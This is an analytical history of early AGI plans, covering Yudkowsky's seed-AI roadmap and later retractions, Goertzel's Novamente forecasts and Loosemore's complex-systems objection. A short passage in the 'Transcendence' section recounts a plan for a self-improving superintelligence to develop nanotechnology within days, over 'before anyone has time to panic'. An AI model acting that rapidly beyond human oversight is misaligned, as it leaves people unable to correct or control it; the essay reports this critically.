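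A competent programmer could implement the first two abilities for almost any field. The other two, in a form that works for every field, are much of what people mean by intelligence. Yudkowsky's design put these two in the shared framework, so that someone writing a cash-flow module would only have to describe cash flow. This division of labour is sensible, but it shifts the hard work to the people who write the framework.

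Yudkowsky planned to design the first Aicore himself, in six months to a year. It would be deliberately simple, and he expected it to improve itself at least as well as Eurisko did. He postponed the abilities that distinguish a seed AI from other programs: altering its own design, learning new fields unaided and forming flexible symbols.

Aicore Two was to be a rewrite in the best version of Flare available by then, with the most popular domdules moved into the core. Its common formats would allow a "Planetary AI Pool", in which AIs around the world shared what they had learned. If one word processor learned that its owner liked to put a date on each diary entry, others could download the habit and try it.

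He did not expect the pool to become intelligent. The AIs in it would be no smarter than the best that one machine could achieve, so the pool would mostly apply huge amounts of computing power to small adjustments. He also worried that it would produce all its interesting results in the first two days. Hanson had made the same objection to the seed AI, arguing that the easy improvements come first.

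### The self-optimizing compiler

Yudkowsky expected that after a few years of use, Flare and Aicore would have a large library of modules that could understand programs. Some would translate other languages into Flare, and others would translate Flare into fast machine code. Together they would form a self-optimizing compiler, an idea he credited to Dan Clemmensen, another Singularitarian. The AI could then read and rewrite every part of its own code, including the machine instructions. Programmers could write the AI in the richest and slowest form of Flare, and it would still run quickly.

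He thought this stage might need no new research because volunteers would already have done the experiments. But the translation depends on the AI having "a reasonable understanding of the logic behind the program". He wanted it to turn machine code back into readable source with names and comments, which an ordinary compiler usually discards. The instructions that add a tax to a price can be identical to those that add a tip to a bill, so a program has to work out what the code is for to restore the right names. Ordinary engineering can produce a translator that preserves what the code does, but recovering its purpose in every case requires something close to a human programmer's understanding.

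Aicore Three would use the compiler to apply the system to itself. Until then, people would have connected the modules by hand, but now the AI would learn the connections by comparing modules and looking for things that vary together. Its makers would document as much of its code as possible in a form it could understand, and it would replace parts of that code with its own versions.

Yudkowsky doubted that self-improvement would take off at this point. He thought it required not only self-reference but also "a fundamental spark of creativity, of smartness", which he wasn't sure the system would have. He expected a superbly optimized program with some new tricks but no ability to do scientific research or hold a philosophical conversation. So every stage up to Aicore Three could succeed without producing a capable AI programmer, which is step 1 of the argument.

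### Elisson and the short step

Elisson was meant to provide what Aicore Three lacked. Its builders would take the best Aicore, remove the remaining shortcuts, and explain everything to the AI in a form it could manipulate, from individual instructions to the reasoning behind the design. They would teach it to judge designs for a mind by how well each would represent, predict and manipulate reality. Then, Yudkowsky wrote, "We will add the spark of creativity", but he didn't explain how. He referred readers for the design to *Coding a Transhuman AI*, where he had already admitted a major gap in symbol formation.

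But he also wrote that once the AI fully understood itself, it would be "only a short step up to self-invention". He reasoned that if a massive search through all possible designs could find an innovation in theory, any self-modifying mind that understands search trees should be able to find it in practice. A search tree is a branching diagram of choices, in which each path from the trunk to a tip is a complete design.

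To see how much "in practice" has to cover, suppose a design consists of yes-or-no choices and a computer can test a million designs a second.

| Yes-or-no choices | Possible designs | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 1 million | 1 second |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 13 days |
| 60 | about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37,000 years |
| 80 | about 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 38 billion years |

Each extra choice doubles the work, so a computer a million times as fast can handle only about 20 more choices in the same time. The design of a mind surely involves far more than 80 choices, and testing each design would take longer than a millionth of a second. If each test took an hour, testing every combination of just 20 choices would take about 120 years.

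Yudkowsky's proposal didn't require testing every combination, because a mind that understands search trees can skip whole branches. For example, if 80 choices fall into eight separate groups of ten, and the computer can judge each group on its own, it needs only 8 × 1,024 tests, or 8,192. These take less than a hundredth of a second, while testing every combination would take 38 billion years.

To save that much, the searcher must know how the design divides into parts and how to tell a good part from a bad one. For a mind, this is knowledge of architecture, which is where Yudkowsky had predicted in 1998 that a self-improving program would probably get stuck. If "full self-understanding" already includes this knowledge, the step to self-invention may well be short, but reaching full self-understanding is then the long step. If it doesn't, the remaining search could be hopeless.

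By 2000, AI researchers had understood search trees for decades without finding the design of a mind. An AI would also be faster than they were and could rewrite itself, as Yudkowsky had told More. But the table shows that speed helps little when the searcher doesn't know where to look, and nobody had measured how much an AI would gain by rewriting itself.

He discussed brute force more directly as an emergency measure, in case nanotechnology came first. A team could design a seed AI in advance for the enormously fast computers that nanotechnology would make possible, and wider searches would make up for its lack of intelligence, as they had for Deep Blue. But chess has fixed rules and an agreed winner, which a search for better minds lacks. He said that whether brute force could reach human intelligence was too technical and too deep a question to discuss there, but he thought our evolutionary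 history made it worth trying. Evolution did produce a mind without understanding one, but it took billions of years and tested countless organisms.

### Transcendence

The last stage begins when Elisson shows flashes of intelligence and reaches the limits of its computer. Its makers would then run it on a larger one. Yudkowsky imagined that they might already own a suitable machine, or could quietly rent one for a few days for a couple of million dollars. Otherwise they would continue their research until a much better supercomputer became available.

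He expected the AI to pass quickly from well below human intelligence to well above it, based on the curve from his 1998 model. That model contains no measured multiple, so it gives the prediction no independent support. He also argued, from an untested comparison, that modern humans would be better programmers than Neanderthals, so programming ability should rise steeply near the human level. If the AI instead stopped near human level, he proposed to announce its existence and hope for the best.

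An AI well above that level would develop nanotechnology. Yudkowsky suggested keeping a small laboratory in the basement, with a scanning tunnelling microscope, a DNA sequencer and a machine for making proteins. He thought a superintelligence with this equipment would need a couple of days, or at most a couple of weeks, but admitted that he might be completely wrong. He had described the same sequence more boldly in a post to the Extropians list on 30 August 1999, writing that everything would be over "before anyone has time to panic".

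Step 4 of the argument depends on how many experiments a superintelligence would need and how long each would take, but Yudkowsky didn't estimate either. A superintelligence might need very few because it would learn more from each.

### Six years for the hardest part

Yudkowsky described only Flare Zero as ordinary engineering, calling it "reasonably mundane" and planning to hand it to another programmer. He thought even the first Aicore would require exceptional talent and, probably, further research insights. The unsolved research therefore starts near the beginning of the timeline, though the early versions could be useful before all of it was solved.

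Yudkowsky hoped to release Flare Zero six months to a year after handing it over. The first Aicore would do something impressive after two or three years, and a version for businesses would take about another year. He didn't expect many users in the first four years. That left six years before the 2010 target, and he wrote that if an AI gold rush had begun by the fourth year, "it should be possible to do the rest of the work in six".

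The rest of the work included Aicore Three, the self-optimizing compiler and Elisson. He gave no dates for these stages because he thought it pointless and unrealistic to schedule anything beyond the first versions. The six-year figure is ten years minus four and isn't based on how much work remained.

Yudkowsky called all the development times in *The Plan to Singularity* "wild guesses" that could stretch indefinitely and were less likely to shrink, so the paper is not a confident prediction of AI by 2010. He described Elisson as the deepest research project humanity would ever face, and acknowledged that it might fail and another AI project might replace it. He also tried to choose early stages that would be useful even if the later ones failed.

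But he was confident about the ideas themselves. He wrote that building the AI would require more genius than any single breakthrough in history, but that he wasn't relying on finding any more genius. He thought the principles in *Coding a Transhuman AI* and the specific ideas he already had were enough. He added that everyone would probably laugh at this in five years. The joke shows that he expected the details to change, but he still treated the fundamental research as largely done.

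The year 2010 came without a seed AI, and also without the nanotechnology that had made it a deadline.

### From an industry to a private team

The Singularity Institute started in July 2000 with funding from Brian and Sabine Atkins. Yudkowsky later wrote, in a note added to the plan, that much of it had become obsolete and that an AI industry might be unnecessary. The Institute intended to have a private research team build the seed AI in three stages, rather than develop it as open source. He attributed the change to a better understanding of seed AI, which he had set out in *Coding a Transhuman AI 2* and which might reduce the resources needed. He kept the old strategy as a fallback in case the problem turned out to be harder.

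This was a large reversal. He had argued that a lone project would use all its resources on a few simple algorithms and the tools to write them. He had also rejected venture capital, partly because he considered it a net loss for a company to keep its code private and have ten full-time programmers instead of one programmer and a thousand volunteers. By April 2001, when he last modified the document, he thought a private team might be enough.

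He based the new estimate on improved ideas and cited no working program. Better ideas can greatly reduce the work a project requires, so the new estimate could have been right. But theory alone had cut the estimated effort from an industry to one team within about a year. Neither estimate was therefore much of a guide to how hard the problem is, and it was sensible to keep the fallback.

### What became of Flare

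The Institute kept Flare and kept it open source. *PROJ: Flare*, a July 2001 proposal on the Extropians list, explained that AI needed better programming tools in general and certain features that Flare would have. On 24 July Yudkowsky announced the project's formal launch, with the programmer Dmitriy Myshkin as leader. KurzweilAI's *XML-based 'Flare' programming language project launched* (2001) quoted Yudkowsky as saying that current tools for AI were inadequate and that Flare would let an AI examine and tinker with its own source code.

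In the foreword to *Goals of Flare* (2001), headed "Earth needs Flare", the Singularity Institute promises solutions to problems that programmers could not realistically solve in any other programming language.

Programmers on the lists were less sure. In a reply to Yudkowsky, one objected that an AI would constantly move pieces of itself in and out of memory, and that translating them to and from XML each time would be too inefficient. Yudkowsky explained that Flare needed XML's structure, a flexible tree whose parts can carry notes, and that the text format would matter only when someone saved a program or wanted to look inside it. This removes the most obvious waste, but the efficiency of the internal format would still depend on an unfinished design.

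Flare was also compared with LISP, a much older language popular in AI. An overview by the Singularity Institute (2001) pointed out that LISP already represents programs and their data in the same form, as lists. A LISP program can therefore inspect and rewrite LISP programs, including itself. Flare's main addition was the notes. In *Flare vs LISP*, Yudkowsky argued on SL4 that languages such as Perl and Python had no standard way to attach a note to an arbitrary object and let other programs find out what it meant.

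That might have been convenient. But researchers had been able to write self-modifying programs in LISP for decades, and none had become a seed AI. Access to its own code lets a program change itself, but doesn't help it identify improvements. An SL4 member named Samantha made the same point in March 2004, doubting that basing a language on XML would in itself be a huge advance. Mark Waser (2004), in *RE: 'Singularity Realism'*, agreed, but said that he wanted programs that other programs could easily generate and manipulate, and that XML nearly guaranteed this.

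The end of the Flare Project is poorly documented. Its website lists a team of five, including Yudkowsky, and describes the design and many of its features as "proposed". An anonymous, undated remark on the Tcl wiki, a site for users of another programming language, claims that Flare never won any support and then died. This is weak evidence, but Flare certainly did not become the common language of the software industry, as Yudkowsky had imagined.

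Flare's failure is weak evidence on whether seed AI is possible, because Yudkowsky had never put Flare on the critical path. It is a better test of his planning, since Flare was the easiest and most conventional item on the timeline, and the one he thought an ordinary team could finish.

### A theory of what a mind contains

The harder item was a theory of intelligence. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) divided a mind into five levels, each built from the one before: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. A sensory modality, such as vision, is a system that does much more than receive a picture. He argued that earlier researchers had assumed AI could do without senses, when they should have asked what the senses contribute to thinking and found a replacement.

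He mainly criticised "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle explains intelligence as an equation explains the motion of planets. He thought human intelligence comes from many specialised systems that depend on one another. He compared them to the heart, which does not catch prey but which a hunter needs in order to run. He advised AI designers to assume that the problem is always harder than it looks, even after allowing for this rule.

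The theory fits poorly with the short step to self-invention, as one of Yudkowsky's own examples illustrates. He imagined an eye that needs five independent genes, each carried by 20 per cent of a population, which gives an individual a 1 in 3,125 (0.2⁵) chance of having all five. He used this to explain why every member of a species must share its complex organs, but the arithmetic also applies to a designer. If a system needs five parts and each has five possible versions, only one of which works, there are 3,125 combinations. A designer who can test the parts separately needs at most 25 trials, while one who sees no result until all five are right may need all 3,125. The more the parts of a mind depend on one another, the closer its designer is to the second case.

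Yudkowsky argued that human designers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead. Evolution needs every intermediate stage to be useful in itself, but people can add several parts at once because they know how the parts will work together. They could therefore start with crude versions of all the necessary systems, which might form a complete but "imbecilic" mind. Once that mind had any intelligence at all, its makers could use it to help build the rest.

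This is a better account of how a seed AI might start than *The Plan to Singularity* gives. It explains why the first version need not be as good as a human mind, and it replaces the spark of creativity with a list of parts. But a very weak tool may help little, and Yudkowsky had still not measured the multiple on which his 1998 model depends. Someone who knows that a mind needs concepts may also have little idea how to program them. He acknowledged that complexity has to be of the right kind, with the right systems doing the right things in the right way.

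Later progress has not supported his attack on simplicity. He dismissed the early claim that neural networks shared the brain's architecture, writing that comparing them to an earthworm's brain would have been fairer but still wrong. He listed neural networks among the methods that stand alone, can learn many tasks and are not generally intelligent. That was true of the networks of 2002, but the most general AI systems since then are neural networks trained by fairly simple methods on enormous amounts of data and hardware. In *The Plan to Singularity* he had explicitly denied that a few simple principles and a lot of hardware would be enough.

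### What Yudkowsky took back

In September 2008 Yudkowsky published a series of posts about his early mistakes (GreaterWrong, 2008). He labelled his earlier selves by year, as "Eliezer1997" or "Eliezer2000", and criticised them as if they were other people.

Yudkowsky made his technical retraction in *My Best and Worst Mistake* (2008). As a young man he had refused to define intelligence because he had seen researchers choose a poor definition, write a program that met it and declare success. He had also seen projects fail because they insisted on elegant mathematics, and concluded that no neat equation could describe real intelligence. *The Plan to Singularity* turned this into a flat claim that any kind of thinking simple enough to formalise mathematically contributes little to intelligence. By 2008 he thought he had been wrong about that and about academic AI, which he had written off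 as a dead field. He blamed having read too few AI books, and the wrong ones.

His refusal to define terms had allowed sloppy reasoning. "Informal", he wrote, is sometimes another way of saying "held to low standards". Informal reasoning may be a necessary stage on the way to knowledge, but he would no longer draw firm conclusions from it, however inescapable they seemed. By that standard, the short step to self-invention and the sharp jump in the 1998 model would both be only guesses. A reader asked whether the same standard also counted against the Institute's warnings about the risks of AGI. It does apply to them, but a warning can be worth acting on with much less confidence than a construction plan requires.

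Yudkowsky did not regret all of his earlier thinking. His belief that intelligence had no simple explanation had led him to study neuroanatomy, psychology and evolutionary biology, and had kept him from rushing to build his first idea. He still thought that forcing a definition of intelligence before he knew enough would have been a mistake. But he no longer thought an AI should resemble a human brain.

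Yudkowsky also retracted his 1997 argument that a superintelligence would be moral. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he said he had made this error because he had treated morality as a mystery. Some of this confidence remains in *The Plan to Singularity*, where he wanted an AI intelligent enough to "decide what to do next" and wrote that nobody was in a position to be picky about the kind of Singularity they got.

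Even then he had not ignored the danger. He wanted a provisional goal system in Aicore Two, in case the Planetary AI Pool took off unexpectedly, and a much safer one in Aicore Three. In 2001 he published *Creating Friendly AI*, which treats benevolence as something programmers have to design, so that an AI keeps its good intentions when it rewrites itself. *Creating Friendly AI* assumes that a seed AI is possible, so it does little to support step 1. If anything, it makes the project harder, because the builders have to understand the AI's goals as well as make it work.

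The change took several more years to complete. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that he looked back on his 1997 proposals in late 2002. He introduced this account with the story of another would-be AI builder, who had accepted the need for Friendly AI and was horrified that he had almost destroyed the world.

Yudkowsky lost confidence in his early methods and in the good intentions of any AI they produced. He still believed in an intelligence explosion, in which a self-improving AI could rapidly surpass people, and defended this view against Hanson later in 2008. His retractions mostly affect step 1. He did not abandon steps 2 and 3, although they had also rested on informal reasoning.

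A later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, used Yudkowsky's record to argue against giving his predictions special weight. In a follow-up, its author wrote that each stage of Yudkowsky's career seemed to rest on a dramatic and overconfident belief about technology. One example was Yudkowsky's early view that nanotechnology would probably kill everyone within a decade or so. The author also thought it had been unreasonable in the early 2000s to be very confident in a fast takeoff, because its supporters had not yet addressed many of the arguments for a slow one. The author had described these examples as cherry-picked, so they cannot show how often Yudkowsky was wrong overall.

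A commenter replied that all pioneers have mixed records, and that they are more useful for showing which ideas deserve attention than for the exact probabilities they assign. This is a fair defence of Yudkowsky's decision to study self-improving AI in 1998, when few others did, but a weaker defence of his belief in 2000 that he already had enough ideas to build one.

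## Goertzel's Novamente and the ten-year forecast

Ben Goertzel also thought he had enough ideas to build an AGI, and he had a small company writing the program. Goertzel, a mathematician who co-edited the book for which Yudkowsky wrote *Levels of Organization*, had described his system, Novamente, in a 29-chapter manuscript. Goertzel (2004) quoted the manuscript's draft conclusion in *Artificial General Intelligence Research*, a message to SL4. He wrote that AGI was hard but far from impossible, and that he believed Novamente was one of many possible solutions. He said the project needed a small group of programmers and scientists working on AGI full-time.

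### Ten years, with conditions

In 2006 Goertzel gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". At a conference three years later he said he had only seven years left, according to the magazine The New Atlantis (2009), which covered the event. The magazine added that his original forecast was ten years "if we really tried". The countdown may have been a joke, but the ten years would start only when the serious effort did, so if nobody had begun by 2009, all ten still remained.

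Goertzel (2007) gave other dates in a talk published early that year. He thought powerful AGI was quite possible by 2020 if there was a concerted effort to fund the field, and said he had picked that year partly because it had "a nice ring to it". He thought Novamente might get there in five years if it had enough funding and everything went right. He also estimated that a "fully functional, artificial infant" would take seven to ten person-years of programming and testing, or about one year with a bit more money. Novamente then had three full-time staff, so the extra money would have had to pay for another four to seven people.

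Around 2010 Goertzel estimated the cost of the project. He wanted about ten AI programmers, five people to make the software run efficiently on many machines, five for robotics, five to build a virtual world, and enough support staff to bring the total to 33. At American salaries this came to about $5 million a year, and he bet that in five years the team could build an AGI with the abilities of a toddler.

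| Year of forecast | Goal | Condition | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Positive singularity | "If we really tried" | 10 years |
| 2007 | Powerful AGI by any computer-science method | Concerted funding of the field | By 2020 |
| 2007 | Powerful AGI through Novamente | Enough funding, and everything goes right | 5 years |
| 2007 | Artificial infant | A bit more funding | 1 year |
| About 2010 | AGI toddler | 33 people and $25 million | 5 years |

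The last two goals are far short of a singularity. Goertzel guessed that getting from a toddler to a Nobel-prizewinning scientist might not take much longer, but he didn't estimate how long, or how much each improvement would help with the next. Nearly all the detail in his plan is about step 1 of the argument.

### How Novamente was meant to work

Goertzel divided the job into building a "proto-AGI" and teaching it. In *Post-Embodied AI*, Goertzel (2004) defined a proto-AGI as a system that has the structures general intelligence needs but not yet the knowledge to use them. He expected it to rewrite all its own code only after its original design had made it highly intelligent. Novamente therefore needed more machinery at the start than Yudkowsky's seed AI and relied less on self-improvement.

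Novamente was built around a shared store of knowledge called the Atomspace. This is a network of nodes, which stand for things and ideas, and links, which stand for relations between them. A link can also point to other links, so the program can store a statement about a statement. Nodes and links have weights, which can record how likely a statement is to be true.

One of Goertzel's examples was the sentence "Ben just gave Izabela the red ball." Novamente could turn simple sentences like this into nodes and links, with a person correcting its mistakes. If someone also gave it the rule that whoever receives a thing has it, Novamente could apply the rule to the sentence and infer that Izabela had the ball. The inference is probabilistic. If the program is 90 per cent sure that Ben gave her the ball, and the rule holds 95 per cent of the time, the chance that she has it is at least 85.5 per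 cent.

Without attention allocation, inference soon has too many combinations to check. A million stored statements make about 500 billion pairs, and a computer that checked a million pairs a second would need almost six days to try each pair once. Attention allocation was meant to prevent this by giving computing time to the items that seem most important. If it picks out the right thousand statements, the computer can check all their pairs in half a second. But if it leaves out the rule about giving, the program can't work out who has the ball, however good its logic is.

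Novamente was to learn procedural skills, such as fetching a ball, by evolving small programs. It used the Bayesian optimization algorithm (BOA), which tests many candidates, identifies which features tend to occur together in the best ones, and generates new candidates with those combinations. BOA therefore tries to discover which choices belong together, knowledge that Yudkowsky's search through designs would have needed.

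The training took place in a simulated world built on a video game engine. The AI controlled one humanoid figure and its teacher another, and by early 2007 they were playing fetch and testing whether the AI remembered that a hidden object still existed. Goertzel thought an AI could in theory become intelligent without a body, but would be much harder to teach. Cyc, Lenat's store of common sense, had 14 logical definitions of "in", but Goertzel thought none quite captured the word's meaning. An AI that had put thousands of objects in boxes would have examples to learn from.

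Goertzel argued in *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007) that human-level AI might first appear in virtual worlds. Proulx (2007) describes Goertzel's proposal for talking parrots in the online world Second Life, which would learn language from thousands of users.

### Making the parts work together

Goertzel's company used individual parts of Novamente in consulting projects in biology and language analysis, for customers that included the US National Institutes of Health and an army intelligence command. Goertzel said this work didn't get to the essence of general intelligence, because the customers needed only fairly simple pattern mining and language processing.

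Goertzel's case for AGI depended on what he called cognitive synergy, in which each part of the system helps the others when they get stuck. Suppose a ball rolls behind a box. The network has to keep a record of the ball, attention to select the facts about the box, inference to work out where the ball is, and program learning to find a way to walk round the box. Inference could also suggest which programs to try, and the results would give it new facts. If this works, each part has a much smaller search to do, but if it doesn't, a mistake in one part becomes bad input for the rest.

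In 2004, Goertzel identified the most important uncertainty as whether BOA could learn programs of 500 to 1,000 nodes if it were integrated more deeply with PTL, Novamente's inference system, than his team had done so far. Some readers had told him that BOA and PTL were not enough and that the design needed a better learning algorithm. He replied that if the deeper integration worked, Novamente almost surely needed no other learning algorithm. Even if each of 500 nodes had only two possible values and the shape of the program were fixed, there would be about 10¹⁵⁰ combinations, so BOA's success depends on how much of the search the integration removes. Goertzel believed it would remove enough, but he didn't report an experiment that showed it.

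He also remarked that these critics never said what the better algorithm might be. That is a fair complaint about how useful the criticism was, but a gap in a design is still there when the critic can't fill it. To readers who found the design too complicated, he answered that he wished it were simpler, and that every simpler design he knew of seemed unworkable. (Richard Loosemore's objection to such designs goes further, and concerns whether anyone can predict what so many interacting parts will do.)

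Even combining two sources of the same knowledge was harder than Goertzel had expected. Cyc contained the rule that a person who receives something then has it, but in a different form from the one Novamente produced from English sentences, so connecting the two took substantial inference. Typing the rule in again in simple English worked better.

Cognitive synergy remained a conjecture for years. *Cognitive Synergy between Procedural and Declarative Learning* (2011), by Goertzel, Pitt and colleagues, presented it as a hypothesis. Goertzel, Ke and colleagues offered what they called a qualitative argument for CogPrime, the successor to the Novamente design, in *The cogprime architecture for embodied Artificial General Intelligence*. *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017) restated the idea in category theory, a branch of mathematics, as a hopeful step towards proving theorems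 about it and measuring how much synergy a design achieves.

In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) suggested that evidence may be lacking because the synergy is "tricky", so a system with some parts missing or badly connected gets little of the benefit. This would explain why a half-built AGI looks no better than an ordinary program. But a half-built system that will never become an AGI looks the same, so a funder who accepts the explanation still can't tell a good design from a bad one.

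### OpenCog and Hyperon

In 2008 Goertzel's team released much of Novamente as open-source software called OpenCog. Early uses included controlling virtual pets and drawing conclusions from statements that other software had extracted from text. Volunteers and researchers added to it. The programmer Linas Vepstas wrote a pattern matcher that grew into a way of programming the Atomspace.

OpenCog turned out to be hard to use and scale up. When two developers connected it to Torch, a software library for neural networks, OpenCog ran considerably slower than the neural software. By about 2020, several developers wanted to rebuild it almost from scratch. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting system, Hyperon, which keeps the Atomspace and the theory of cognitive synergy. Its developers planned to reimplement the earlier components for inference, program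 learning and attention.

The main addition is a programming language, MeTTa. A MeTTa program is itself part of the Atomspace, so it can inspect and rewrite other programs there. Flare was supposed to make this easy too, but neither language specifies how a program would recognise an improvement. Goertzel said he had long thought AGI researchers should resist inventing languages, because they could find 30 years later that they had spent their careers on that instead of on AGI. He made an exception for MeTTa because his team had already built several prototypes and knew what it needed.

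The 2023 paper describes Hyperon as work in progress, with a tentative roadmap. It says that large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, are too simple in structure to reach human-level AGI, even as the centre of a larger system. As of October 2026, neither OpenCog nor Hyperon had become a human-level AGI, and the most capable general-purpose systems were built around large language models.

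### Goertzel's explanation of the delay

Goertzel mainly blamed a lack of money. The company had to support itself through consulting, so customers' needs largely determined which components it built. In 2007 he said the design was about 40 per cent implemented, and around 2010 he gave the same figure. He pointed out that 40 per cent of a brain does not provide 40 per cent of its abilities, especially if that 40 per cent was chosen to suit commercial projects.

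Goertzel also complained of technical obstacles. In 2004 he said that existing operating systems and programming languages wasted the team's time, and by 2023 problems of scale and usability were the main reason he gave for rebuilding OpenCog. These complaints are consistent with the one about money, since the 33-person team would have included five people to work on such problems. But a team funded in 2010 would have started with software that its developers later decided to replace.

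### What an untested condition leaves open

The ten years ended in 2016 without a singularity. Goertzel's prediction was conditional, and the effort he asked for had not begun: around 2010 he expected to have a handful of people working full-time for two years. His forecast therefore didn't fail as an unconditional prediction of AGI by 2016 would have, but it didn't succeed either. The lack of funding is not evidence that funding would have been enough.

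The forecast's chance of coming true also depends on how likely its condition is to be met. If the project has a 10 per cent chance of being funded, and a 60 per cent chance of success once funded, its chance of succeeding by that route is only 6 per cent. Someone who remembers "ten years" but forgets the condition will be far too optimistic.

Some of the conditions were also too vague to test. Nobody can say how much effort counts as really trying, and "everything went right" could include the research succeeding, in which case the forecast can't be wrong. The version of about 2010 is much better because it specifies the staff, the budget, the time and the result. Goertzel allowed that it might take seven or eight years instead of five, but even then he expected dramatic progress, visible to anyone, within three to five years.

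In December 2004 Goertzel's non-profit institute tried to raise $80,000 to finish a Novamente agent by the end of 2005 that could talk and act in a simulated world. In early 2007 he said this project was "just getting started", with an agent that walked awkwardly and had done little language learning. A delay of more than a year on a small and fairly conventional task may suggest that money was not the main obstacle, although a shortage of donations could explain it.

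Webmind, his previous company, is a more serious problem for his explanation. It had more than 120 employees, and a research team of 45 worked on AGI there between 1998 and 2001. At full strength for three years, that team would have put in 135 person-years, not far short of the 165 in the later plan. Goertzel wrote around 2010 that he had been refining the same design since about 1996. But Webmind organised its software differently, as independent agents spread across many computers, and he concluded that the technology of the time couldn't support that approach. Webmind shows that a large team was not enough, though the same team might have done better with a later version of the design and faster machines.

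Most of the experts surveyed in *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) shared Goertzel's preference for combining several techniques over relying on one. But the experts doubted that his remedy, massive funding, would make much difference, particularly if it went to only a few approaches.

Goertzel kept making forecasts. By March 2024, when *Is the AI Singularity Coming?* (2024) discussed his views, he expected an AGI singularity between 2027 and 2032.

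## Loosemore's complex-systems objection on SL4, 2005–2006

Some of Goertzel's readers doubted that the parts of Novamente would work together as he hoped. Richard Loosemore, a researcher interested in both AI and cognitive psychology, made a more general objection. He argued on SL4, mainly against Yudkowsky, that nobody can tell from the design of an AGI's parts how the whole will behave, so a designer can't decide what the whole should do and work back to the parts.

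Yudkowsky had asked Loosemore for one example of a useful technical understanding that came from chaos theory. Loosemore (2005), in *The Relevance of Complex Systems*, answered that chaos theory has no relevance to AI and was not what he meant. A complex system, in his sense, has many fairly simple parts that do some computation, exchange messages, respond to outside influences and adapt. Most such systems behave chaotically, and some lock into one state. A few become orderly, with regularities in the whole that nobody seems able to derive mathematically from the rules for the parts. He added that systems with very different local rules often show the same regularities. If so, nobody can infer the rules from the regularities either.

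Loosemore thought AI designers were trying to work back in this way. They want a program that reasons well about evidence, so they build it out of small units that reason about evidence. But the parts of such a program need not themselves reason about evidence. He expected a program built this way to work well for a while on a few well-organised facts from its programmers, then gradually stop working. He compared this to tiling a gently curved space with a flat pattern, which seems to fit as long as the area is small. He thought the only way to find out what a design would do was to build a complete version and let it develop in a real environment.

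### The Game of Life

Loosemore's example was the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised around 1970. It runs on a grid of square cells, each alive or dead, and each cell has eight neighbours. At every step, all the cells change at once according to two rules:

- A live cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are alive. Otherwise it dies.
- A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive. Otherwise it stays dead.

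Here is what happens to one pattern of five live cells, marked O:

```
Step 0     Step 1     Step 2     Step 3     Step 4
. O . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . O .    O . O .    . . O .    . O . .    . . O .
O O O .    . O O .    O . O .    . . O O    . . . O
. . . .    . O . .    . O O .    . O O .    . O O O
```

At step 0, the dead cell on the left of the second row has three live neighbours, one above it and two below, so it is alive at step 1. The live cell in the top row has only one live neighbour, so it dies. After four steps the original shape is back, one cell lower and one cell to the right. This pattern is called a glider, and it will keep travelling diagonally until it meets something, even though the rules don't mention movement.

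Loosemore asked whether anyone could find a function that takes the rules of Life as its input and gives descriptions of all the regular forms as its output. He wrote that this function "does not exist". He gave no proof, but mathematicians have proved something similar. Patterns in Life can carry out any computation, so no general method can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out. The history of the game also supports him. Conway chose the rules after trying many others, and his colleague Richard Guy noticed the glider while following the growth of a different pattern.

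But people have also engineered things in Life. In 1970 Bill Gosper and others at MIT found a "gun" that fires a new glider every 30 steps. Other enthusiasts designed logic gates that use streams of gliders as signals, and in 2000 Paul Rendell completed a Turing machine, a simple kind of general computer. None of these builders could derive all of Life's forms from its rules, but they needed only a few reliable parts that somebody had found by experiment. The example supports Loosemore's claim that experiment has to come first, but it also shows that people can engineer a system whose behaviour they cannot derive in general.

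Some facts about the whole do follow from the rules. A cell's next state depends only on itself and its immediate neighbours, so no pattern can spread by more than one cell per step, even if nobody can predict its future.

### Would an AGI be complex?

Loosemore's objection also needs the premise that a working AGI would be a complex system. In a postscript in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (2006), he said that he saw overwhelming indications of complexity but that it "might not be the case". Yudkowsky had already gone some way towards the premise in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, which described intelligence as a "complex supersystem" of interdependent processes, though he didn't mean that nobody could derive its behaviour.

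Loosemore expected most of the complexity to come from learning. A reasoning program may be quite predictable as long as its programmers supply the concepts. It becomes harder to predict when it has to form its own concepts and connect them to things in the world, because the parts that do this have to adapt to one another.

In 2008 Loosemore listed four warning signs in a system's parts: they remember earlier events, they change over time, they treat individuals of the same type differently, and they respond out of proportion to what affects them. A critic objected that many working AI programs have all four. Loosemore replied that the trouble would dominate only in a full AGI that learned on its own for a lifetime. The critic then cited Google's search system, which arguably had all four features and had been stable for about a decade, and complained that Loosemore offered no way to estimate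 how large a system must be before design fails. This gap is serious because, without an estimate, a designer can't tell how soon the problem will appear, or whether it will appear at all.

If the premise is true, it affects step 4 of the five-step argument as well as step 1. A seed AI trying to improve itself, like its programmers, can't derive which change to its parts will make the whole more intelligent. It has to build and test each new version. Suppose that each test takes a month and one change in 20 helps. A program that tests one change at a time will wait 20 months, on average, for each improvement. If it has enough computing power to run 20 tests at once, it will find at least one improvement in about 64 per cent of months. Faster thinking might help it choose better candidates, but the tests will still take time and computing power, and step 4 assumes there are no bottlenecks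 of this kind.

### Epicycles and infinite computers

The design Loosemore attacked most often was based on Bayesian decision theory, in which an agent gives each possibility a probability, revises the probabilities as evidence comes in, and chooses the action with the best expected result. For example, someone who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of rain might see dark clouds, raise the figure to 80 per cent and take an umbrella.

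Loosemore compared believers in this approach to the followers of Ptolemy, the ancient astronomer who explained the motions of the planets with epicycles, small circles whose centres move along larger circles. When the predictions were wrong, astronomers could add more circles. Loosemore thought both groups had mistaken a formula that roughly describes a system for the mechanism inside it.

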